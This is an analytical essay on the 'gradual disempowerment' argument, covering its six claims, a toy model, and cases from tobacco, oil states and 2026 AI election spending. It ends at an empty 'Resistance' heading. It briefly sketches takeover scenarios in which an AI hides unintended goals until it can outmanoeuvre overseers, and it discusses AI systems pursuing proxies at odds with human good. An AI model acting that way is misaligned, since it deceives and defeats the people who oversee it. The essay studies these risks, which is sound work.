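# Mutual reinforcement of human disempowerment across the economy, culture and the state

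## The gradual disempowerment argument

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because artificial intelligence (AI) gradually takes over the work for which these institutions have always needed people. Jan Kulveit, of the ACS research group at Charles University, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research, contributed equally to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that set out the scenario in January 2025. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A version appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The title of CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from October 2026, suggests that the idea reached a general audience more slowly.

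Most writing on catastrophe from AI deals with deliberate misuse or sudden takeover. In a takeover story, an AI system acquires goals that its developers did not intend, perhaps hides them for a time, and then acts abruptly once it can outmanoeuvre everyone who might stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires neither misuse nor sudden takeover, in which capabilities improve in small steps and no AI has to seek power. A firm automates its analysis because a rival has done so, and a ministry automates its casework because software is cheaper than clerks. Each decision makes sense for the organisation making it, and organisations that refuse to automate lose ground to those that do.

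*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the later stages with a story about a company board. The first firms to adopt AI prosper, and their competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI advisers and the share price plummets, because the advisers had the better business strategy. The AI systems follow directions throughout, but they pursue proxies for success that only roughly match what is good for people. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, since every system could do what its owner asked while their combined actions drifted away from what people want.

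The idea has forerunners, several of whom Kulveit and colleagues name. Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that machine learning would make society better at getting what it can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) described a "production web", in which companies automate, prefer to trade with other automated companies because the deals close faster, and eventually form a closed loop with no incentive to protect human well-being. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) described accumulating risks, smaller harms that wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers its collapse. Kulveit and colleagues extend work on single systems to the economy, culture and the state together.

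### Explicit and implicit influence

The economy, culture and the state are societal systems, meaning large structures that people act through and that shape their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls such a system aligned to the degree that it produces what people want, applying to institutions a word that researchers mostly use for AI. The paper claims only that these systems are roughly aligned, not that they are just. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that the alignment is imperfect, citing wars and pollution as failures and longer lives and greater wealth as successes.

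People keep the systems aligned through explicit and implicit influence. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking, boycotting or regulating. Implicit influence comes from a system's need for people's work, taxes, obedience or attention, so people have it even when they aren't trying to steer anything. For example, even if a worker has never voted or joined a union, her employer must pay her enough to turn up, and a government that taxes her wages does better if she is healthy and skilled.

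Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more than explicit influence. Explicit influence also depends partly on implicit influence. A strike is deliberate, but it succeeds only where the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts only if the boycotters have money to withhold. If people were needed less, they would therefore lose some explicit influence too. Voting is a harder case, since citizens have a legal right to vote whatever their economic use. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to count for less once the state needs little else from voters, but nobody has observed a modern society in that condition. They say this lack of examples is why implicit influence is easy to overlook, but it also makes the size of that influence hard to establish. The closest comparison they offer is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil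 revenue and tax their citizens little.

### How each system depends on people

In the economy, people earn and spend. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas have worked to supply it, mostly for their own gain, and because the buyer has earned money by working too. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures for the United States in which consumer spending is "fairly stable" at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. People therefore account for most of both demand and supply.

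US consumer spending fell from 81.8% of GDP in 1932 to under 54% in 1942, according to official data in *Shares of gross domestic product*, a FRED table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The wartime low did not leave Americans powerless, because the government needed them in factories and in the army. A low consumption share is therefore not by itself a sign of disempowerment.

The labour share has fallen in a more lasting way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the same series at 66.2% at the end of 1960. The series covers only nonfarm business, so its level is not comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite for the whole economy. Another official measure, which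 tracks employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). These numbers undercut the description of the labour share as "remarkably stable". They do not show that AI caused the decline, because the nonfarm share had already spent most of the years since 2010 between 54% and 57%. Workers also still receive about half of the economy's income, which suggests that the economy still needs them a great deal.

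Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines could not do. Someone still has to decide what a calculator should calculate. AI could take over that judgement too, along with the jobs that displaced workers might otherwise move to. Wages might not fall at first. In a simplified model based on simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024), wages rise while some tasks remain for people but collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence of safety. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which would speed up the change. Most people get their spending money from wages, so as they lost influence as workers they would also lose it as consumers, unless redistribution or ownership of capital made up the difference.

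"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. It draws on the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas as variants that compete to spread, and notes that ideas have always needed human hosts. Useful ideas, such as recipes or money, helped the communities that held them and spread with those communities. Harmful ideas spread too, but those that ruined their hosts tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful an idea could become, though not enough to rule out ideologies that led to genocide.

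AI can write, select and pass on cultural material, and AI systems may in time make up much of the audience. An idea could then keep spreading even after it had ruined the people who held it. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text became training data for later models, including models from other companies that now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The paper describes the harm as small. The case is good evidence that AI systems readily reproduce some patterns, but weaker evidence that those patterns can spread without people, since people did much of the spreading.

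Alignment is also hard to define for culture, because culture can satisfy people by changing what they want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects human welfare. That is reasonable, but elsewhere their argument defines alignment by people's preferences rather than their welfare.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Following Charles Tilly's history of European states, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this need helped make governments more responsive, because a ruler who wants productive workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. But a state can also use schools to indoctrinate the people it depends on, a possibility raised by the title of Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?*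 (2022), which the paper cites on schooling.

AI could loosen each of these ties. Taxes on the profits of AI could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could do the work of security forces, whose members might refuse orders, and could let a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Software could also draft laws and decide cases. That would remove officials who use discretion in applying rules, and it might leave citizens with laws they could not understand without a machine's help.

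### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative if people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, and absolute if they struggle to meet basic needs.

Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss. The economy might grow quickly and people might live comfortably on dividends or a universal basic income, while more and more economic activity, such as building computing infrastructure, served AI operations. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares the cultural effect to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. A government could reduce crime and petty corruption and keep holding elections, while politicians relied on AI to determine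 what to enact and even what the existing law is.

Rising prices could lead to absolute disempowerment. AI operations would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and could outbid them because they would use the same resources more productively. Necessities would become expensive even as total output rose, though entertainment might be almost free. Suppliers might then stop making resource-intensive goods whose buyers have little money. Absolute disempowerment could also happen politically, if a state that no longer needed its people came to manage them as a risk.

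The first condition does not lead to the second on its own. People with secure claims on a fast-growing economy could go on buying food for a long time. They would become destitute if those claims failed, for instance because a government cut their income or stopped protecting their property, so their fate would depend on the state as well as the market. Writers also disagree about how bad the comfortable version would be. 80,000 Hours grants that some forms of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, and its reasons for doubt include the possibility that the outcome might not be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues count even a prosperous version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose.

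### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims, in this order:

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and economies, that broadly produce what people want. Nothing in the systems themselves guarantees this.
2. Two things maintain the alignment: deliberate human action, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift from what people want.
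4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and so widen the gap.
5. The systems are interdependent, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others.
6. If the systems become increasingly misaligned, especially in a correlated way, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps to the point where they cannot sustain themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

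One could accept the first four claims and still reject the last, because people have often used one system to correct another. Governments regulate firms, public opinion brings down governments, and stigma can make it hard for an industry to recruit. If people lost control of only the economy, they could vote for redistribution, and if AI-made media became harmful, they could ask the state to regulate it. Disempowerment would then be partial and might be temporary.

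*Gradual Disempowerment* answers this objection by arguing that the economy, culture and the state are interdependent. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that permit more replacement and some on winning over the public, and both bring it further profit. The answer rests on three claims: the links between the systems do not favour human values, using one system to repair another makes people more dependent on the system doing the repairing, and similar incentives push all three systems in the same direction.

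Much of the conclusion depends on the economy, culture and the state making one another's failures worse. If each could fail only for its own reasons, a delay in any one of them would leave people with some influence they could use to repair the others. The loss of influence would last only if those repairs also failed, and it would be global only if competition between countries contributed. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that states which gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence would fall behind states which did not. The paper is cautious about interdependence, saying that misalignment in one system "can aggravate" misalignment in another and that the effects "may be mutually reinforcing". That is easy to accept, but the sixth claim also requires the damage to spread faster than people can use their remaining influence to undo it.

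## How a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can use one system to correct another, but argue that the same channels can carry influence that harms people.

### The channels between the systems

An appendix to *Gradual Disempowerment* traces influence in all six directions between the economy, culture and the state. Companies affect politics through campaign donations and culture by owning the platforms on which people read and watch. Governments decide by regulation which industries can make a profit, and they decide through schools what children learn. Culture shapes what people want to buy and which policies voters will tolerate.

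Most of these channels work the same way whether or not the result is good for people. A campaign donation buys the same advertising whether it comes from a nurses' union or a hospital company that has replaced its nurses with software. If AI moves income from the union's members to the company's owners, the company can outspend the union without any change to the donation rules. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that people with less economic power pay for fewer independent news outlets, think tanks and universities. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all human mental work.) The public would then know less about what companies and governments were doing.

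Some channels favour people by design. Companies and software cannot vote, and many countries limit campaign donations. But legislatures can change these rules, so keeping them depends on people's influence over the legislature. Sahoo proposes stronger barriers, including controls on the movement of capital, limits on corporate political speech, and cultural institutions that neither companies nor governments can direct. But taxation and regulation also cross from one system to another, so a complete barrier would stop voters from using the state to tax a company as well as stopping the company from buying political influence. A useful barrier would have to be selective, and people would need enough political influence to decide what it let through.

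### How repair shifts the burden

Using one system to restore the influence people have lost in another can leave them more exposed even when it works, because they come to rely on the system they used. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

Redistribution is the clearest case of a loss of economic influence becoming a loss of political influence. Suppose AI has replaced most workers, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. People can buy food and rent homes again, but a household that could once look for another employer if it lost its wages now has one source of income, and the government sets the amount. As in a rentier state, the government no longer needs healthy, skilled citizens to fund itself, because its revenue comes from AI companies. If a later government cut the payments, people could vote, protest or sue, but they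 could not go on strike.

Duvenaud expects this arrangement to be unstable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that people living on a basic income would become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. That would give the government a reason to weaken its citizens' ability to pressure it. This is speculation, and retired people are a partial counterexample. Many live on state pensions, which governments are often reluctant to cut because retired people vote. However, they live alongside workers who pay taxes and expect pensions themselves, and a fully automated economy would have few such workers.

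A different kind of redistribution might put less of the burden on the state. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then have an income without a new political decision every year, although the state would still have to protect their investments.

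A government that tries to protect people from harmful AI-made media creates a similar dependence. It needs the power to decide which messages are harmful and what AI systems may help people do, and citizens have to trust officials to use that power well. Duvenaud observes that almost everyone wants to stop AI from helping people build bombs, but that a government could use the same kind of control to stop it from helping them organise an effective protest. He thinks the government might end up with AI systems that do whatever it asks while everyone else has restricted versions.

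People could instead try to control the state by making it more democratic, for example through frequent referendums. Officials would find it harder to ignore the public. But if AI systems produced most of what voters read and watched, any drift in public opinion would also become law faster than it would through a legislature, leaving people less time to change their minds.

Kulveit complains that discussions of these problems often turn into a shell game, in which people answer a concern about one system by pointing to another. When he says that automation could reduce people's economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute. When he says that states may become less responsive, they reply that cultural values and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he raises cultural drift, they look to economic or political remedies. He grants that each reply is reasonable on its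 own, but AI reduces the need for people in all three systems, so the system expected to compensate may be weakened too.

The complaint is fair against someone who changes the answer each time, but weaker against someone who picks one system and explains why people would keep control of it. It also doesn't show that shifting a burden is always a mistake. Insurance companies routinely take on other people's burdens, and they mostly get into difficulty when too many customers claim at once.

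### Why the systems might fail together

People could lose influence in the economy, culture and the state even if none of these systems affected the others, because companies, broadcasters and ministries each have their own reasons to replace people with AI.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that failed in unrelated ways. For example, a country with a corrupt government might still have honest newspapers, and courts could keep working through a financial crash. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that AI would remove some of this protection, because one technology could replace human judgement in every institution at about the same time.

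Companies and states have similar but not identical incentives to replace people with AI. A politician cannot dismiss voters the way a company can dismiss workers, and a law may require a human judge to sign a ruling long after software could have written it. If the state came to rely on AI ten years later than companies did, people could use those ten years to regulate the companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition between countries would put those that delayed at a disadvantage. That seems plausible for armies and industry, but less so for courts or elections, where a country loses little by moving slowly.

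Correlated failure is different from mutual reinforcement. Two systems can decline together because the same technology affects both, without either making the other worse. If wages and trust in government fell at the same time, that would not establish that one had caused the other. The shared incentives do, however, weaken the institutions people would otherwise use to repair the damage.

### Losing the ability to respond

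Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt have since described a more general version of the problem. *Disempowerment spirals* (2025) defines such a spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it. Their main example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, and each success makes the next one harder to prevent.

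People's capacity to respond to a loss of influence can be divided into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what would help), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting a group to act together). AI could plausibly affect each one. People who got their news and advice from AI systems might not notice that their influence was shrinking. People without wages might notice but lack the money to fund a campaign. Even people who had money and understood the problem well might fail to act together if surveillance made organising dangerous.

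Douglas and Cotton-Barratt also argue that the point of no return usually comes well before total loss. A country at war can lose the factories it needs to make weapons while it still holds most of its territory. Similarly, people might still be voting and drawing comfortable incomes when they could no longer reverse the decline. Davidson is more hopeful because he thinks the slow pace would let people understand the problem as it developed and respond better than they could today. But a slow pace helps only if people recognise the problem before the point of no return, and Douglas and Cotton-Barratt concede that it is usually impossible to say exactly when that point comes.

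The two writers' examples show that spirals happen, but not how common they are. One example is HIV, which destroys the immune system that fights it, but most infections provoke an immune response that clears them. Societies have corrective feedback too. For example, workers who lose their jobs can get angry and vote for regulation. The examples therefore don't settle whether AI would set off a spiral, and the writers say they have no tight argument that most existential risks take this form.

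### Could the connections keep people in power?

Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state, if they start out good for people and reinforce one another, would not keep one another good. For example, if people still own most of the wealth, they remain the main paying audience for culture, even when AI produces it. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy people who were flourishing. He therefore thinks economic power would probably preserve cultural power.

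A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that culture and the economy can both go wrong even when they are tightly connected, since the feedback can run in either direction. The co-author worried less that people would fail to get a basic income than that the public would come to believe in handing power to AI as fast as possible. Davidson answered that he did not think human power was guaranteed, but he thought people would have a strong incentive to keep it and AI advice to help them.

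The objection shows that interdependence could protect people as well as harm them, but it relies heavily on the systems being good for people to begin with. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the systems are good for people largely because they need people. Once that need disappears, the systems' past support for one another is weaker evidence that they will continue to provide it.

### A toy model

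The following toy model is an illustration for this text, and its numbers are arbitrary. Human influence in the economy, culture and the state runs from 0 to 1. At each step, influence in a system changes by

0.2 × (average of the other two − 0.5) − 0.05.

The first part represents the connections between systems, which help a system if the other two average more than 0.5 and harm it if they average less. The final 0.05 is a steady loss of human influence as AI replaces people.

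The average across all three systems rises if it starts above 0.75 and falls if it starts below, because 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5) equals the loss of 0.05. This threshold is 0.5 + (loss ÷ 0.2), so a loss of 0.08 would raise it to 0.9.

| Economy at start | Culture and state at start | Loss per step | Average at start | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.75 | All reach 1 by step 3 |
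| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Economy recovers; all reach 1 by step 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.75 | Economy rises to 0.39 by step 5, then falls; all reach 0 by step 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.9 | All reach 0 by step 13 |

When human influence in the economy starts at 0.3, it rises for five steps, which would look like a recovery to anyone watching only the economy. Human influence in culture and the state falls from the first step, and by step five it has dropped to about 0.74 in each, too low to keep supporting human influence in the economy. Lowering the loss to 0.03 would still save all three systems after three steps, but not after five, when human influence in the economy is at its highest.

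Removing the connections would not help, since every system would then lose 0.05 per step until it reached zero. Doubling their strength from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the threshold to 0.625, and the economy could recover even from 0.3. If only the economy suffered the steady loss, the threshold would fall to about 0.58. Whether human influence recovers or declines therefore depends on how much influence people have at the start, how strongly the systems repair one another, and how much AI reduces that influence in all of them at once.

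Real conditions could change in either direction. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI would strengthen some harmful incentives but also help people see what was happening and coordinate, and that it was unclear which effect would be stronger. The steady loss is another simplification. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If unrest or regulation slowed the adoption of AI, the loss would shrink and the threshold would fall.

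Sahoo's paper on policy myopia contains a more detailed model, though it tracks only one institution's capacity to question and change AI recommendations. Capacity falls by up to 8% a year as the institution delegates more decisions, and by a further 9% when staff do not use it. Under these settings, capacity passes the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years with milder settings and 8 to 12 with harsher ones. Sahoo concludes that standard remedies delay the outcome without preventing it. But the equation multiplies capacity each year by a number no greater than one, so capacity can never recover in the model. The result therefore cannot be good evidence that recovery is impossible in practice.

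### Which system leads

Davidson reads *Gradual Disempowerment* as arguing that people first lose their incomes, and then lose cultural and political influence as a result. On that reading, showing that people will stay rich would answer most of the argument. Kulveit replied that culture has its own dynamics and largely determines what consumers want. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts about American politics. They have almost no economic power, he said, yet they influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that the comparison partly fails because people would own the AI systems that produced culture.

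In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) describes a cycle that begins with culture. A culture that no longer serves people produces bad politics, which produces bad economic regulation. That regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which changes culture further. Sahoo argues that cultural loss is especially dangerous because people whose values have changed may not feel that they have lost anything, whereas they notice when they lose their jobs. As evidence that this has already begun, Sahoo says that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only one source, from 2014.

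The chain in *Memetic Capture* is a loop, so it does not by itself show that culture must come first. Companies usually introduce the AI systems that change culture, and they do it to make money. Davidson accepts a version of this in which economic competition encourages companies to deploy AI and people then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, including the belief that AI ought to succeed humanity. Although the pressure in that version is economic, people's beliefs can change while they still have plenty of money.

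The order in which people lose influence over these systems affects which warnings would be useful. If they lose economic influence first, falling wages and a shrinking labour share should give some warning. If culture changes first, wages and the labour share might stay high even as people stopped wanting to keep control. Sahoo therefore proposes an index that would track how much popular culture people create, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they still interact with one another, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Such an index could show that AI was replacing people in culture, but people would still have to judge whether this was bad for them, using values that the same culture had helped to form.

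## What the examples show

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about mutual reinforcement with historical cases and the recent behaviour of AI companies. For each case, it helps to ask whether one system influenced another, whether the loss of human power then compounded, and whether people corrected it. Evidence that one system influenced another proves little on its own, because the economy, culture and the state influence each other all the time.

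### Tobacco

Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry as a case of companies using economic power to influence both government policy and cultural attitudes. In the United States the campaign began in December 1953, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer. The historian Allan Brandt, in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), describes how the heads of the main cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and asked a public relations firm for help. The companies needed only to persuade smokers that scientists still disagreed, and in January 1954 they ran a statement to that effect in more than 400 newspapers. They also influenced Congress. A 1965 law put a mild warning on cigarette packs but for several years stopped states and federal regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements.

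For a long time the tobacco industry's influence did reinforce itself, because sales paid for advertising and lobbying, which protected sales. Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, the peak year, according to *Tobacco Use* (1999), a history by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking caused lung cancer. Congress banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 1971. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states that had sought to recover the cost of treating smokers, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their marketing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration lacked power over tobacco, but Congress gave it that power in 2009, three years after a federal judge found that the companies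 had conspired to deceive the public. Smoking also became much less socially acceptable, as people came to object to it in offices, restaurants and aeroplanes. The share of adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to 18% in 2012, according to the Surgeon General's fifty-year review of 2014, and to 11.5% in 2021, according to the CDC.

Tobacco is therefore good evidence that economic power can damage politics and culture, and that a society can correct the damage before it loses the means to do so. But the correction was slow. The Surgeon General's review estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. The correction also relied on scientists, judges, journalists and legislators whom the tobacco industry could mislead or pay but could not replace. AI might both influence their work and do it in their place, and we cannot learn from the history of tobacco how well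 a society corrects an industry after that has happened.

### Taxation and representation

Rentier states are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because their governments need their people less. The reasoning is that a government funded by taxes needs people to earn money, declare it and pay tax on it, so taxpayers can demand a say in return. A government with oil revenue can avoid this bargain and spend some of the money on keeping powerful people loyal.

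Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. He found at least some support for three explanations: low taxes and patronage reduce the demand for democracy, oil pays for stronger security forces, and oil-based growth does not bring the social changes that usually accompany democracy.

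Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-dependent countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. For example, a badly governed country may rely on oil because its other industries have failed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and some of their tests suggested that it made them more democratic.

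Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the oil income until that decade, when many governments took control of it. The timing fits the theory, since oil income can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government receives it. Ross's review of the field, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), concluded that petroleum tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Ross is a party to the dispute, but that conclusion is narrower than his original one and easier to defend.

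None of these comparisons separates the effect of taxation from the other effects of oil. Jonathan Weigel came closer in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), which studied a property tax campaign in a large Congolese city. The campaign sent collectors to a randomly chosen subset of 356 neighbourhoods. Only about 12% of owners in those neighbourhoods paid, but residents became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings with the government or submit evaluations of it, an increase of roughly a third. This is strong evidence that taxing people makes them demand more from the government, but it does not show that the government gave them more, or that people who are used to voting would stop caring about politics if the government stopped taxing them.

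That last case matters most for gradual disempowerment, which is partly a prediction about established democracies. Norway had been a democracy for generations when companies found a major oil field there in 1969. It now puts its oil revenue into a national fund and, since 2001, has followed a guideline that limits what it spends from the fund to the expected return. Oil did not make Norway authoritarian, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway also kept taxing wages and spending heavily, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so its example applies less to a democracy that could do without its people.

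Even authoritarian oil states have depended on workers and soldiers. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah of Iran's revenue, and in February 1979 his army declared itself neutral, which ended the monarchy. When Venezuelan oil workers struck against Hugo Chávez in 2002 and 2003, he dismissed about 18,000 of them and stayed in power. A government with AI workers could also survive a strike, perhaps without the temporary loss of production that Chávez faced, and one with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about its army declaring itself neutral. If AI replaced officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers, the evidence from rentier states would probably understate the danger, though we cannot tell from it by how much.

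Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use the rentier comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI, through a surcharge on the use of AI models, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. They also say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Saudi Arabia is a rich country whose citizens have little say in how it is run, so it illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. The proposal also illustrates the shifted burden, because a state that lived on AI taxes would itself resemble a rentier state. However, the surcharge would apply only to final consumption, so the state would still depend on people having money to spend. Consumers would therefore keep some influence, unless most of their money came from the state.

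### AI companies in American politics

Kulveit and colleagues say that companies building AI already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits. The 2026 midterm elections are the best test so far of what happens when they act on it. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate its spending with candidates.) By comparison, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to MIT Technology Review.

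The money came from two opposed camps. Leading the Future supported light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, supported stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

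According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the industry money was meant partly to punish legislators who promoted state AI rules. The main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may still have learned from the defeat that writing an AI law can bring well-funded opposition.

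The industry did worse in November. Two committees, one of them part of Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary campaign for the House. A group that supports stronger AI rules then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost too (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

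Leading the Future had a much better record overall. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But win rates are weak evidence of a group's influence when it supports candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Money spent on a safe seat might still earn the winner's gratitude, which election results don't measure.

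Some evidence suggests that the spending provoked the opposition it was meant to overcome. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign-finance observers attributed the retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These measures are clearer evidence than the candidate races, because Democrats won Senate seats across the country in November and would probably have beaten some of these Republicans anyway. Before the election, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had cautioned that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

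AI companies tried to turn economic power into political power, but we can learn little about compounding from their attempt. The donors' money came largely from investments, and little of it can have come from replacing workers so far. The two camps also spent against each other, which is hard to reconcile with a single incentive pushing all companies in the same direction. A run of victories that led to weaker rules, faster automation and still more money for the next election would have been worrying.

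Kulveit and colleagues also note that companies with large investments in AI own most of the biggest social media sites. In March 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought his social network X in a deal that valued X at $33 billion. The purchase gave an AI developer direct ownership of a site where millions of people read the news. But Musk already controlled both companies, so the deal is weak evidence that AI profits had bought new influence over culture, and it does not show that users changed their minds.

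### State laws as a correction

While the industry was raising money, legislatures were passing the kind of law that Leading the Future wanted to override. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

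Industry opposition probably weakened these laws, though it did not prevent them. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after much of the industry campaigned against it. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final version caps them at $1 million. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these laws might not survive.

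The laws show that people can still use the state to constrain AI companies. But the laws mostly address catastrophic accidents and misuse, and none of them would stop a company from replacing its staff or a ministry from automating its decisions. A developer could comply with all three laws while people lost influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Resistance

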